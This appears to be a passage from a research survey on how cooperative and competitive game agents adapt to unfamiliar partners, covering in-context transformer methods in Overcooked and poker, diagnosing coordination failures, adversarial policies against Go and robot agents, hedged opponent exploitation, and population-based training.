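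The held-out partners differed from the training partners only in their random seeds. They had learned to adapt in the same way, from the same kind of cooks, so these results concern new partners that adapt in a familiar way. A study with 25 people was a harder test, since nobody had designed how they would adapt. Teams with the level-2 agent delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for an earlier method called PACE. Their success rate also rose over the five episodes of a round, while PACE's stayed flat.

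No learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with all adaptive partners in repeated coordination games, according to a 2022 proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that Biswas and colleagues cite. Nested training avoids this limit by assuming that the partner reasons one level below the ego agent. Biswas and colleagues have not yet modelled partners that reason at higher levels. A partner that also always tries to go first would be a useful test, because the level-2 agent expects its partner to follow. Each LOLA agent in the Chicken Game similarly expected the other to swerve.

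## Can transformer agents adapt to strangers from context alone?

A transformer with fixed weights can adapt to some unfamiliar agents, but two experiments with versions of Overcooked gave conflicting results about how much. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its agent improved over the first 15 episodes with new partners. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no improvement over 100 episodes in agents trained for the same purpose.

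### How a fixed network can change its play

Like Weis and colleagues' recurrent networks, an agent built on a transformer keeps its weights fixed and adapts to the history in its input. If o stands for an observation, a for the agent's action and r for a reward, its policy is

π(aₜ | hₜ), where hₜ = (…, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The history can span several episodes, with the oldest steps dropping out once it exceeds the context window. If a partner ignored the plates in the first episode, a suitably trained network will fetch them itself in the second, because the first episode is still part of its input.

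The training methods come from work on single agents that face unfamiliar tasks. They carry over to unfamiliar partners because, to the ego agent, a partner with a fixed policy is part of how the environment responds.

Algorithm Distillation, which Laskin, Wang and colleagues published in 2023, trains a network to imitate the process of learning. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent first learns each task from scratch, and the researchers record everything it does on the way from random to expert play. The transformer then minimises

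loss = −Σₜ ln π(aₜ | hₜ)

over the recorded actions, including the bad ones. The history has to span several episodes in the order in which they happened. Because the learner plays a little better in each later episode, a network that predicts its actions well has to turn a record of poor play into slightly better play. At test time the network reads its own record, plays slightly better, adds the result to the record and continues from there.

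The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which Lee, Xie and colleagues published in the same year, does not imitate learning. It receives a set of past steps D from one task, in any order, together with a current state x, and predicts the best action a*:

loss = −ln π(a* | x, D)

Someone must supply the best actions, usually by training an expert for each task. A network with the lowest possible loss would output

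P(a* | x, D) = ∫ P(a* | x, z) P(z | D) dz

This formula differs from the one for ToMnet only in the predicted action, which is now the ego agent's best response to an agent of type z instead of the action z would take. Drawing an action from this distribution amounts to posterior sampling, which means picking a partner type with probability P(z | D) and playing the best response to that type.

In 2024, Yuheng Jing, Kai Li and colleagues applied this approach to competitive games in *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-context Learning*. Their transformer, TAO, learns from recorded games, and they claim that it is equivalent to posterior sampling. Even if the equivalence is exact, it depends on a prior set by the training opponents, so it does not help with a stranger to whom that prior assigns zero probability.

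### CooT and partners with hidden preferences

CooT uses the Decision-Pretrained Transformer's objective but keeps the task fixed and varies only the partner. The partners have hidden preferences, set by bonuses and penalties for particular events, as in ZSC-Eval. For example, one partner may lose 20 points whenever it takes an onion from a dispenser, and another may gain a little for standing still. Each partner again has its own best-response agent.

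The training data come from 36 such pairs. The paper's main text attributes all 36 to this method, but its appendix attributes 15 of them to MEP, a method that encourages varied behaviour within a population. For each pair, Wang and colleagues built 125 contexts of five episodes and combined each context with 70 states, which gives 315,000 examples. The correct answer for each state is the action that the partner's best response would take. The states do not continue the episodes in the context, so the network has to work out the partner's preferences from the context and cannot succeed by extending a sequence.

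At test time, CooT starts with an empty context. Each finished episode enters the context, and once there are five, each new one replaces the oldest. CooT also receives a few recent states from the current episode.

The test partners come from the same generator of hidden rewards as the training partners, so they mostly have new combinations of familiar preferences. The researchers used ZSC-Eval's selection method to choose ten for each kitchen, or 15 in a kitchen with several recipes. Wang and colleagues argue that the test partners are more unfamiliar than this suggests, because the average divergence between the actions of training and test partners was 0.33, compared with 0.30 between a random policy and the test partners. But a random policy gives some probability to every move, so it can diverge less from a test partner than a policy that strongly favours different moves. The comparison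 shows that the training and test partners behave differently, but not that they are different kinds of partner.

The table shows average returns with the test partners. HSP is a recurrent policy trained by reinforcement learning with a population of partners that have hidden preferences. Behaviour cloning imitates the same best responses as CooT but receives only the current state, so it has no information about the partner's past.

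| Kitchen | CooT | HSP | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 38.3 | 41.1 | 26.2 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 46.0 | 29.4 | 9.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 28.3 | 21.4 | 10.8 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 129.5 | 134.0 | 108.8 |
| Bothway Coordination | 101.9 | 55.0 | 99.0 |
| Average | 68.8 | 56.2 | 50.8 |

About three quarters of CooT's average lead over HSP comes from the Bothway Coordination kitchen, where behaviour cloning does almost as well as CooT. The lead there probably comes more from imitating good play than from adapting. The kitchen with several recipes gives better evidence of adaptation. In that kitchen, a version of behaviour cloning with memory of the current episode scored 22.0, while CooT, which also has earlier episodes, scored 46.0.

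Access to earlier episodes is not enough. Wang and colleagues also tested two agents that compress past episodes into a short vector, and both had lower average returns than HSP. One of them, PACE, learns to identify its training partners as an extra task, much as Lanctot and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors agent did, but its average return here was only 36.0. Wang and colleagues suspect that the compression loses details that matter for coordination and that training several components together is unstable.

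### How quickly CooT adapts

Averaged over the five kitchens, CooT's return rose during the first 15 episodes with a new partner and then stayed about level until the test ended at episode 50. In a shorter test in Coordination Ring, CooT scored 29.6 in the first episode and averaged 39.6 over the first five, so it averaged about 42 in episodes two to five. Most of the improvement therefore came after a single episode. In Counter Circuit, CooT barely improved early on, scoring 21.3 in the first episode and averaging 22.7 over the first ten.

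A better second episode does not prove that CooT has learned about its partner, because the first episode is the only one with an empty context. Another experiment avoids this problem by switching CooT to a new partner after several episodes, so that its context is full but describes the previous partner. The researchers used a partner that disliked standing still, one that liked standing still and one that avoided picking up dishes. They counted the episodes CooT needed to reach the return it normally got with the new partner.

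CooT needed 6, 5, 6, 2, 2 and 1 episodes to recover from the six possible changes of partner. Its context holds five episodes, so the old partner disappears from it after five episodes with the new one. The three slow recoveries took about that long. In the three fast ones, CooT recovered while most of its context still came from the old partner.

Returns in Coordination Ring also varied with the amount of context, from 33.9 with one episode to 34.4 with three, 41.1 with five and 36.0 with seven. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline at seven to outdated information, since a partner's visible behaviour changes as CooT changes its own. The differences are not much larger than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 3.7 for this kitchen in the main test.

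CooT could be recognising which of its 36 training partners a stranger resembles, or it could be inferring the stranger's own preferences. PLASTIC, an older method, keeps a probability for each partner in a fixed library and plays the stored best response to one of them. It scored 19.4 in the Coordination Ring kitchen, about half of CooT's 38.3. This suggests that CooT does more than choose from a list, but behaviour cloning, which ignores the partner's history, also beat PLASTIC there. PLASTIC may have scored poorly because its stored responses work badly with anyone except the partner they were made for.

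The researchers also had 36 people play Coordination Ring, each playing eight rounds with each of four agents in random order. Teams with CooT averaged 63.5 points per round, compared with 53.0 for an agent trained with the MEP population, 51.0 for behaviour cloning and 40.5 for HSP. Half the participants chose CooT as the best partner. In written comments, nine people described CooT as adapting to them, but three said the same of behaviour cloning, which has no memory and cannot adapt. People improve with practice, and some may have credited the agent with their own progress.

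### Hiding earlier hands from a poker player

Poker allows a more direct test of context because play divides into separate hands, and an experimenter can hide the earlier ones. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) uses one transformer to condense each finished hand into a vector and another to condense those vectors into a summary of the session. Separate networks process the cards and bets of the current hand, so the researchers can remove the summary without changing the rest of the agent.

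The agent trained by reinforcement learning against strong versions of itself, earlier checkpoints and a set of hand-written players with typical human faults, such as betting too aggressively or too cautiously. The tests used two small poker games, Kuhn poker and Leduc Hold'em, with winnings measured in big blinds per hand. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand of poker.

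In Leduc, the agent won about 1.0 big blinds per hand from the flawed players used in training, while an agent trained only by self-play won about 0.5. Throughout training, the first agent's results against a separate set of hand-written players stayed close to its results against the training players. Murgoci and colleagues report that the agent won roughly twice as much with the history of earlier hands as without it. The comparison is fair because every session starts with no earlier hands, so the network has experience playing without them.

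The result in Kuhn poker is harder to interpret. Against the training players, the agent won about 0.38 big blinds per hand, compared with 0.03 for the agent trained by self-play. Against the held-out players, its average winnings hardly rose during training, but its share of the achievable winnings rose. The two measures differ because progress against opponents from whom little can be won barely changes the average.

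Murgoci and colleagues wrote both sets of flawed players, none of which change their policies. Beating them therefore doesn't show that the agent could handle an opponent that adapts to it. Weis and colleagues found that a learner can extort a network by exploiting how the network adapts in context.

Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, give their transformer more help. At each decision in Leduc, 15 of its 25 input numbers are running rates of how often the opponent has folded, called or raised in five kinds of situation. The network doesn't have to learn how to keep count, only how to use the counts. It first learns to predict opponents while playing an equilibrium strategy, and then trains its own policy on a mixture of two targets:

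policy loss = λ × (difference from equilibrium play) + (1 − λ) × (difference from the best response)

λ = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε/0.40)

Here ε is the opponent's exploitability, the amount per hand by which a best response can beat the equilibrium result. The network trains on the best response alone when ε is 0.40 or more, and λ keeps it closer to safe play when the opponent is close to equilibrium.

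The researchers made 50 training opponents by distorting the equilibrium strategy, and 12 test opponents by the same procedure with different random numbers. The test opponents were therefore new, but of the same kinds as the training opponents. On average the transformer won 0.106 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play would have won from the same cards.

Much of this average comes from one opponent, which raises constantly. The transformer gained 0.821 against it, and the average gain falls to about 0.04 without that opponent. The transformer did worse than equilibrium play against four of the 12 opponents. Its largest loss, 0.171, came against a player that calls somewhat too often, although a best response could have won 0.23 from that player. In this test, adaptation worked mainly against opponents with large faults.

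### A benchmark with almost no improvement

Jing and colleagues built their benchmark, ICRL4AHT, on OvercookedV2, a version of the game in which each cook sees only the five-by-five area around itself. The recipe can change after every correct delivery. A correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, and in some kitchens a cook must give up 5 points to see the recipe.

The researchers produced 80 training teammates with four reinforcement-learning methods that encourage variety, and kept only teammates that averaged more than 20 points. They then trained a separate ego agent from scratch with each teammate and recorded its progress, which gave about 150 million steps after filtering. Algorithm Distillation learned from these histories. For the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, they relabelled each step with the action that the fully trained ego agent would have taken. They also trained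 a third sequence model, AMAGO, to maximise reward from the same data.

The test teammates were all hand-written, in four families of five versions each, and in most sampled states they chose different actions from the training teammates. One set of tests used six kitchens from training, and another used two new kitchens. The table shows average returns over all four families. The middle row leaves out test wide, one of the six training kitchens.

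| Test | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | AMAGO | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| The same without test wide | 11.3 | 12.0 | not reported | 8.9 |
| Two new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

(The paper's running text quotes other averages for the familiar kitchens, but its detailed results show that those figures belong to single kitchens.)

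Jing and colleagues conclude that the transformers often do worse than random play. In the familiar kitchens, this is almost entirely due to one kitchen, test wide, where Algorithm Distillation averaged −7.9 and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer −15.9. Both transformers averaged higher than random play in the other five. Random play scored 0 in test wide, presumably because it never completed a delivery, so an agent that tries to cook and sometimes serves the wrong soup can score below one that delivers nothing.

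The lack of adaptation is the more important result. The researchers had each agent play 100 episodes with the same teammate, then subtracted its average return in the first 20 from that in the last 20. The average difference was small for every method, and the return curves were mostly flat.

Jing and colleagues then looked for a simple cause:

- **Context length.** The standard context held 500 steps, or five recorded episodes. Extending it as far as 10,000 steps helped in some moderately difficult cases but did not change the overall result in the hardest ones.
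- **Size and training time.** A network with 12 layers instead of four, trained for five times as many updates, scored slightly higher, but its curves stayed flat.
- **Teammate actions.** Adding the teammate's actions to the input raised Algorithm Distillation's average in familiar kitchens from 8.1 to 9.0, but lowered it from 2.6 to −0.5 in new ones. Returns still did not rise over the episodes.

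These checks make it unlikely that a slightly larger network or longer context would solve the problem, but they don't show whether the training data and the test gave the transformers a reasonable chance to adapt.

### Why the two Overcooked results differ

CooT and ICRL4AHT differ most obviously in how closely their test partners resembled their training partners. CooT's test partners had hidden preferences of the kind it trained with, while ICRL4AHT's hand-written test teammates came from a different source than its training teammates. Jing and colleagues also removed weak teammates from the training set, but one family of test teammates contributes very little, and another can be set to block passages or hoard items. The transformers therefore had to extrapolate to less helpful partners as well as to new styles.

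Distance does not explain the flat curves, however. Jing and colleagues also tested held-out teammates that they had trained by reinforcement learning, like those in the training set. Returns in familiar kitchens were moderately better than with hand-written teammates, but adaptation was still weak. This test is closer to CooT's, but the results still disagree with CooT's.

Partial observability is a more promising explanation for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer's results. The original Overcooked shows a player the whole kitchen, and CooT also receives recent states from the current episode. In ICRL4AHT, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer receives only the current five-by-five view and steps from finished episodes, so it has no memory of the episode in progress. If it accepts a penalty to see the recipe, the recipe stays visible for ten steps, after which the network has no record of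 it. It also has no record of what its teammate was doing before walking out of view. Adding teammate actions does not solve this, because this method receives those only from finished episodes too.

The training signal may explain why Algorithm Distillation fails even though it has a memory of the current episode. Each recorded history contains 146 episodes, over which the learner's return rises to about 40. If the return started near zero and rose steadily, it would increase by only about 1.4 points over the five episodes that fit into the standard context. Each soup is worth 20 points, so such a small trend would be hard to detect among the normal variation between episodes.

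The training histories also leave out most of the experience that made the learner improve. Each learner practised in 1,024 copies of the kitchen at once and updated its policy on all of them, but a history shows only one copy. The researchers kept the 128 copies with the best combination of final return and improvement. The same learner played in every copy, so the copies differed only by chance and this selection partly favours lucky ones. CooT's training signal is much more direct, because every example pairs a partner's past behaviour with the best response to that partner.

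ICRL4AHT also offers little opportunity to observe adaptation. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the two transformers scored almost identically with every family. The table gives the range of returns across those four kitchens.

| Hand-written teammate | Both transformers | Random play |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the recipe but contributes little | 0 | −4.6 to 0 |
| Keeps mainly to its own part of the kitchen | 0 | −5.0 to 0 |
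| Does one stage of the work, as on an assembly line | 9.8 to 12.0 | 5.1 to 10.9 |
| Always takes the most useful next step | 40 | 35.2 to 40 |

With the most capable teammate family, even a random partner scores close to 40, so the teammate produces nearly all of the score. Both transformers score 0 with the two least helpful families. These three families account for half the combinations of teammate family and familiar kitchen, and an agent that always scores 0 or always scores 40 has a flat curve.

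A score of 0 might mean that the transformer failed to adapt or that no agent could do better with that teammate. Training a best response for each teammate would show which, but Jing and colleagues report none for the hand-written families. Wang and colleagues calculated best responses for CooT's test partners. In three of their five kitchens, they found one partner with whom even the best response scored 0, and they excluded these partners when comparing scores with the best response.

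The flat results in test wide and the other remaining familiar kitchen are harder to dismiss, because scores there vary and the transformers had room to improve. Researchers could measure how much of the disagreement comes from what the agents can see by testing CooT on ICRL4AHT's held-out reinforcement-learning teammates, first with the whole kitchen visible and then with the restricted view.

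## When an agent fails with a stranger, what has gone wrong?

An agent can score poorly with an unfamiliar partner for at least four reasons, and the score alone is not enough to identify which. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical failure in the simplest kitchen of the original Overcooked. When people left plates on several counters, published agents stopped making progress and often stood in a corner or repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down.

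Perhaps plates were never on those counters in training, so the agents had no practice in such a kitchen. The agents may have followed a convention that people don't share, such as leaving all the plates to their partner. They may also have mispredicted what the person would do next, or predicted it correctly and still chosen a poor action. The table gives an experiment for each possible cause.

| Cause | Experiment | Result that points to this cause |
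|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar states | Start the ego agent and its own training partner in the states that arose with the stranger | They fail too |
| Incompatible conventions | Do the same for the stranger and its training partner | Both teams succeed, but the ego agent and the stranger fail together |
| Misread stranger | Replace the ego agent's predictions with the stranger's true policy | The score rises |
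| Poor response | Calculate the best response to the ego agent's own predictions | That response scores much higher than the ego agent did |

The experiments that test for misreading and poor response need predictions that a tester can read and replace. An implicit model has no such predictions, so the tester would have to train another version of the ego agent that receives the partner's type as an input. Explicit predictions can make the cause of failure clear. In Riemer and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors test, Llama 2 70B predicted its opponent well but didn't act on its predictions, so the fault was in its response.

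Misreading and incompatible conventions can overlap. In a single round of the lever game, the players choose before either has seen the other act, so skill at reading a partner would not help. If they play many rounds and still pick different levers, at least one of them is failing to learn from what it sees.

### Unfamiliar states in Overcooked

Gessler and colleagues show how easy it is to mistake unfamiliar states for incompatible conventions. In their Button Game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons. Bob sees which of 2N light bulbs comes on and guesses the animal. Counting from zero, button a lights bulb 2a for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. Both players gain 10 points for a correct guess and lose 10 for a wrong one.

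An even-numbered bulb always means a cat, so Bob can guess correctly without agreeing with Alice on which button she should press. Yet ten pairs trained by self-play succeeded with their own partners but often failed with partners from other pairs. Each Alice had settled on particular buttons, and her Bob had not learned what the other bulbs meant. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every Alice. Similar practice would not help in the lever game, where a player who has seen all ten levers still doesn't know which one a new partner will pick.

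The researchers then looked for the same problem in the original Overcooked. They trained ten agents by self-play in ten rounds. Before each round, they let every pairing of the ten play together and saved every tenth state. Each agent then trained only with itself, but started its episodes from randomly chosen saved states, so it met situations that other agents had helped to create. The total amount of training was the same as for ten ordinary self-play agents. The table compares the average scores.

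| Kitchen | Training | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | Ordinary | 214 | 96 | 118 |
| Coordination Ring | With saved states | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | Ordinary | 199 | 138 | 61 |
| Forced Coordination | With saved states | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | Ordinary | 163 | 59 | 104 |
| Counter Circuit | With saved states | 184 | 140 | 44 |

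In two other kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already had a gap of at most 2 points. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the gap in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar states. This is convincing for Forced Coordination, where the gap almost disappeared. In Coordination Ring, cross-play scores doubled, but the remaining gap is more than a quarter of the self-play score. The researchers think this kitchen has two equally good strategies, so conflicting conventions may cause some of the remaining gap.

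The saved states came from the same ten agents that were later paired in the cross-play test, so the procedure prepared each agent for the situations its test partners tend to create. Starting from the same states may also have made the ten policies more alike. Testing them with agents from a separate group would show how much of the improvement extends to partners that didn't produce any of the states.

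Even so, given this result, an ego agent that scores well with new partners in the original game may simply be competent in many states, without having learned much about its partners.

### Kitchens where more states are not enough

OvercookedV2, the version of the game that Jing and colleagues later used for their benchmark, makes cooperation depend on information that only one cook has. In each of its new layouts, one cook can see the current recipe and the other can't. The layouts differ in how the second cook can find out:

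- **Grounded coordination.** The informed cook can pay a small penalty to press a button that shows the recipe to both.
- **Test-time protocol formation.** There is no button, but both cooks learn whether each delivered soup was correct. They have to try out a signal and keep it if it works.
- **Demo cook.** There is neither a button nor feedback, so the informed cook has to show the recipe by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

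Self-play agents avoid the penalty and the trial and error by inventing private signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. They scored roughly 145 to 195 points with their own partners. The table shows their cross-play scores, with and without the saved states. Averages can be negative because wrong soups lose points.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play | With saved states |
|---|---|---|
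| Grounded coordination, simple | −55 | −17 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | −12 | −16 |
| Test-time protocol, simple | −81 | −55 |
| Test-time protocol, wide | −30 | −12 |
| Demo cook, simple | 36 | 112 |
| Demo cook, wide | 40 | 60 |

In the first four layouts, cross-play scores remained negative. An agent that has seen an onion on the middle counter many times still cannot know what a new partner means by it. Gessler and colleagues also tried two methods designed for unfamiliar partners, and neither averaged more than 46 points in these four layouts. In the simple demo layout, by contrast, familiarity with more states tripled the cross-play score, probably because an ingredient in the pot has an obvious meaning to any agent that can cope with the rest of the kitchen.

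The wide test-time layout shows why it is risky to look only at the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. The saved states reduced that gap from 220 to 142 points, but cross-play scores rose by only 18. Most of the reduction came from agents doing worse with their own partners.

### Tests for single situations

Four years earlier, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, had distinguished failures to handle states from failures to handle partners. They borrowed unit tests from software engineering, where each test checks one small case. In their Overcooked tests, the agent being tested starts in a situation where the right action is obvious to a person.

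In some tests, the right action hardly depends on the partner. If a finished soup is on a counter, for example, the agent should deliver it. In other tests, the agent must respond to what the partner is visibly doing, such as by stepping aside for a partner who insists on carrying a soup through a narrow passage. The hardest tests require memory. If the partner has stopped moving, the agent has to notice this over time and take over the partner's work.

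None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. Knott and colleagues then started training episodes from states recorded while two people played together, an approach similar to Gessler and colleagues' later method. Most test scores rose, but the average reward with held-out models of human players stayed the same or fell, so a researcher who looked only at that average would have seen no reason to keep the change.

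A hand-written planner passed 75% of the memory tests although it remembered almost nothing about its partner, so an agent can pass them without recognising what kind of partner it has. An agent that fails may not have detected that its partner stopped, or may have detected it but not learned to take over. Linear probes like those of Mon-Williams and colleagues could distinguish these two failures.

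### Opponents trained to find weaknesses

An opponent can learn to lead an agent into unfamiliar states on purpose, as a partner in Overcooked does by accident. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents against fixed agents in simulated sports between humanoid robots. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The runner's normal opponent won 47% of the time, and the trained adversary won 86%. The adversary stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

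To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, ordinary position. This blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, so the runner had been losing because its policy reacted badly to the sight of the adversary's body, not because the adversary got in its way. Against the normal blocker, the blinded runner did worse than the sighted one, as expected.

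Blockers that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the adversary's wins. Random opponents also produced activity in the victims' networks that was almost as unusual as the activity adversaries produced. Unusual network activity is therefore a poor predictor of failure by itself. The adversary won because training had selected the particular unfamiliar positions that made the runner fall.

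Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the improved runner. It won at least as often as the original had, but it had to trip the runner up instead of confusing it. This suggests that the extra training had repaired at least part of the original weakness.

These robots were not especially capable, so a stronger agent might have resisted. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary won more than 97% of games, even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play better than any human. The same adversary lost to amateurs. It beat KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning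 at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

Two of the four causes could explain this. When KataGo searches ahead, it predicts its opponent's moves as if the opponent were KataGo, so it gets an opponent that plays so differently wrong. It might also misjudge the ring positions themselves, whoever is playing. The first attempt at a defence suggests that the positions were the problem. KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from such positions, much as Gessler and colleagues later did in Overcooked. KataGo was still playing only itself, but the original adversary soon lost all 50 games against one of the new networks.

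The repair did not extend to new opponents. After further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same network, even with KataGo searching much further ahead, by using a slightly different version of the ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three stronger defences:

- **More practice positions.** KataGo's developers kept adding examples as people found them. A new adversary still won 56% of games against the network of May 2024, which was searching very far ahead. Another had beaten a network from late 2023 in 91% of games, at a lower level of search, with a trick that had nothing to do with rings.
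- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defended network beat all the adversaries it had trained against. A newly trained one won 81% of games at a moderate level of search, for less than 5% of the computing cost of the defence. Its success fell to 4% when the network searched further.
- **A different type of network.** A Go program built on a vision transformer, which processes the board in a different way, lost 78% of games to an adapted adversary.

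To a human player, the various rings pose much the same problem. The defended networks learned to handle the versions they had met but not the general pattern, much as Raventós and colleagues' networks failed on new regression tasks after training on only a few. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an agent that meets only copies of itself has little reason to explore such positions. They also found that stopping any fixed attack took little compute, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might still work.

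Adversaries are harder to use for testing cooperation. Knott and colleagues point out that in Overcooked an unrestricted adversary could stand in front of the serving counter, and testers would learn nothing about the ego agent. Testers can instead search directly for settings in which a given policy fails. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that does this without training an opponent.

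### Hedging against a wrong model

If an ego agent is likely to misread its opponent, it can protect itself by not trusting its model completely. Suppose its model predicts that a rock-paper-scissors opponent will play rock 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each. Always playing paper would then win 60% of rounds and lose 20%, for an average gain of 0.4 points per round. But if the opponent actually plays scissors 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each, the same policy loses an average of 0.4 points per round, and against an opponent that always plays scissors it loses every round.

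A simple hedge is to play paper on purpose in a quarter of the rounds and choose at random in the rest. This earns a quarter as much, 0.1 points, and never loses more than 0.25 on average. The table shows a better way to take the same risk.

| Policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Belief is right | Favourite is really scissors | Worst possible opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
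| Simple hedge (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| Better hedge (1/3, 7/12, 1/12) | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| Always paper (0, 1, 0) | 0.40 | −0.40 | −1.00 |

The simple hedge plays paper more often and cuts rock and scissors equally. The better hedge cuts only scissors, which would lose to the rock that the ego agent expects. It plays rock as often as before, which protects it against an opponent that answers paper with scissors. It therefore earns twice as much if the ego agent's belief is right and loses no more if it is wrong.

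In 2007, Michael Johanson and colleagues introduced the restricted Nash response, a general method for finding such policies. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines it through a modified game. With probability p, the opponent must follow the ego agent's model of it. Otherwise, it can play a best response to the ego agent's policy. The ego agent can't tell which opponent it faces, so it plays the best response to the mixture. The result is an equilibrium policy at p = 0 and the best response to the model at p = 1.

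*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) explains that a restricted Nash response is also the most profitable policy against the model among those whose worst-case loss stays below some limit. In the example, the policy changes in jumps as p rises. Up to p = 5/9, the ego agent plays at random. Between 5/9 and 5/6, it plays paper two thirds of the time and rock one third, which earns 0.27 if the model is right and loses at most 0.33. Above 5/6, it always plays paper. The better hedge in the table is one of several solutions at exactly p = 5/9.

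Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm studied a stricter standard called safe exploitation. Over the whole match, the ego agent must expect to earn at least as much as an equilibrium policy guarantees, whatever the opponent does. It may risk only points that the opponent has already given away through mistakes that lose points on average even against equilibrium play. In poker, folding an unbeatable hand is such a mistake. Rock-paper-scissors has none, because random play averages zero against every opponent, so safe exploitation is impossible there and even the small risk in the table would break the rule. Points won by luck don't count, since an agent that gambled them away would fall below zero on average.

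Both approaches start from an equilibrium, which researchers can calculate exactly only in fairly small games. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) relax the guarantee for large forms of poker. Their agent has only an approximate equilibrium policy, so they require it to do no worse than that policy's worst case. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) calculates restricted responses one part of the game at a time and proves bounds on the loss that depend on how accurate the calculations are.

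The right value of p depends on how much evidence supports the model, and that evidence grows during play. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) therefore adjusts p to the agent's confidence over a series of hands, within a fixed risk budget. StratFormer, the poker transformer of Caen and colleagues, learned a similar compromise but has no such limit.

Confidence is a useful guide only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. KataGo was almost certain of winning while it was losing, so a hedge based on its own estimates would not have protected it. In cooperative games, the ego agent has no safe policy to fall back on when its partner can keep the team's score at zero. *Safe Equilibrium* extends hedging beyond zero-sum games by assuming that each of the other agents behaves as modelled with some probability and otherwise acts in its own interest. That assumption offers some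 protection against a partner with different habits, but not against one whose signals the ego agent cannot interpret.

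## Does a broader training population close the gap?

A broader training population narrows the generalisation gap, but no population has yet closed it. Most of the improvement has come from partners that differ in skill or role. Adding more agents of the same kind soon stops helping. In one comparison of five Overcooked populations, the agent trained with the most behaviourally varied population performed worst.

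Most researchers follow a recipe with two stages. They first build a population of K partners and freeze the partners' weights. Then they train one ego agent with partners drawn from this population, and look for the policy π that maximises the average score

(1/K) × (J(π, π₁) + J(π, π₂) + … + J(π, π_K))

where J(π, πₖ) is the expected score with partner πₖ. The partners can't learn, so the ego agent has to adjust to them. Suppose two cooks meet head-on in a narrow passage. They get past each other if both keep left or both keep right, and an agent trained by self-play needs only one of these habits. An ego agent that trains with partners of both kinds earns more if it watches which side its partner takes.

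### Different seeds and different levels of skill

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play, the simplest version of the recipe. The researchers trained 32 agents by self-play, changing only the random seed. They saved each agent before training, when it earned half its final reward, and at the end, which produced a population of 96 partners. The partners vary in habits because of the different seeds, and in skill because of the checkpoints. Saving the weaker partners requires no extra training, since every agent passes through those stages anyway.

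Strouse and colleagues compared Fictitious Co-Play with plain self-play, with 32 agents that learned together, and with an ego agent whose training partner imitated recorded human players. They counted the soups each team delivered in an episode of 540 steps, averaged over five kitchens. The test partners came from three held-out populations:

- a human proxy that imitated recordings not used to train any ego agent;
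- 60 self-play agents that varied in seed, network design and amount of training;
- five untrained networks, as examples of very weak players.

Fictitious Co-Play delivered the most soups with each of the three partners. With the human proxy, it outperformed the ego agent that had trained with a similar proxy.

The next table shows the results for different training populations. "Designs" means that the partners' networks also varied in width and in whether they had a memory.

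| Test partners | Seeds and checkpoints | Seeds only | Seeds, checkpoints and designs | Seeds and designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without the weaker checkpoints, deliveries with the human proxy fell by more than half. Varying the network design helped only when those checkpoints were missing.

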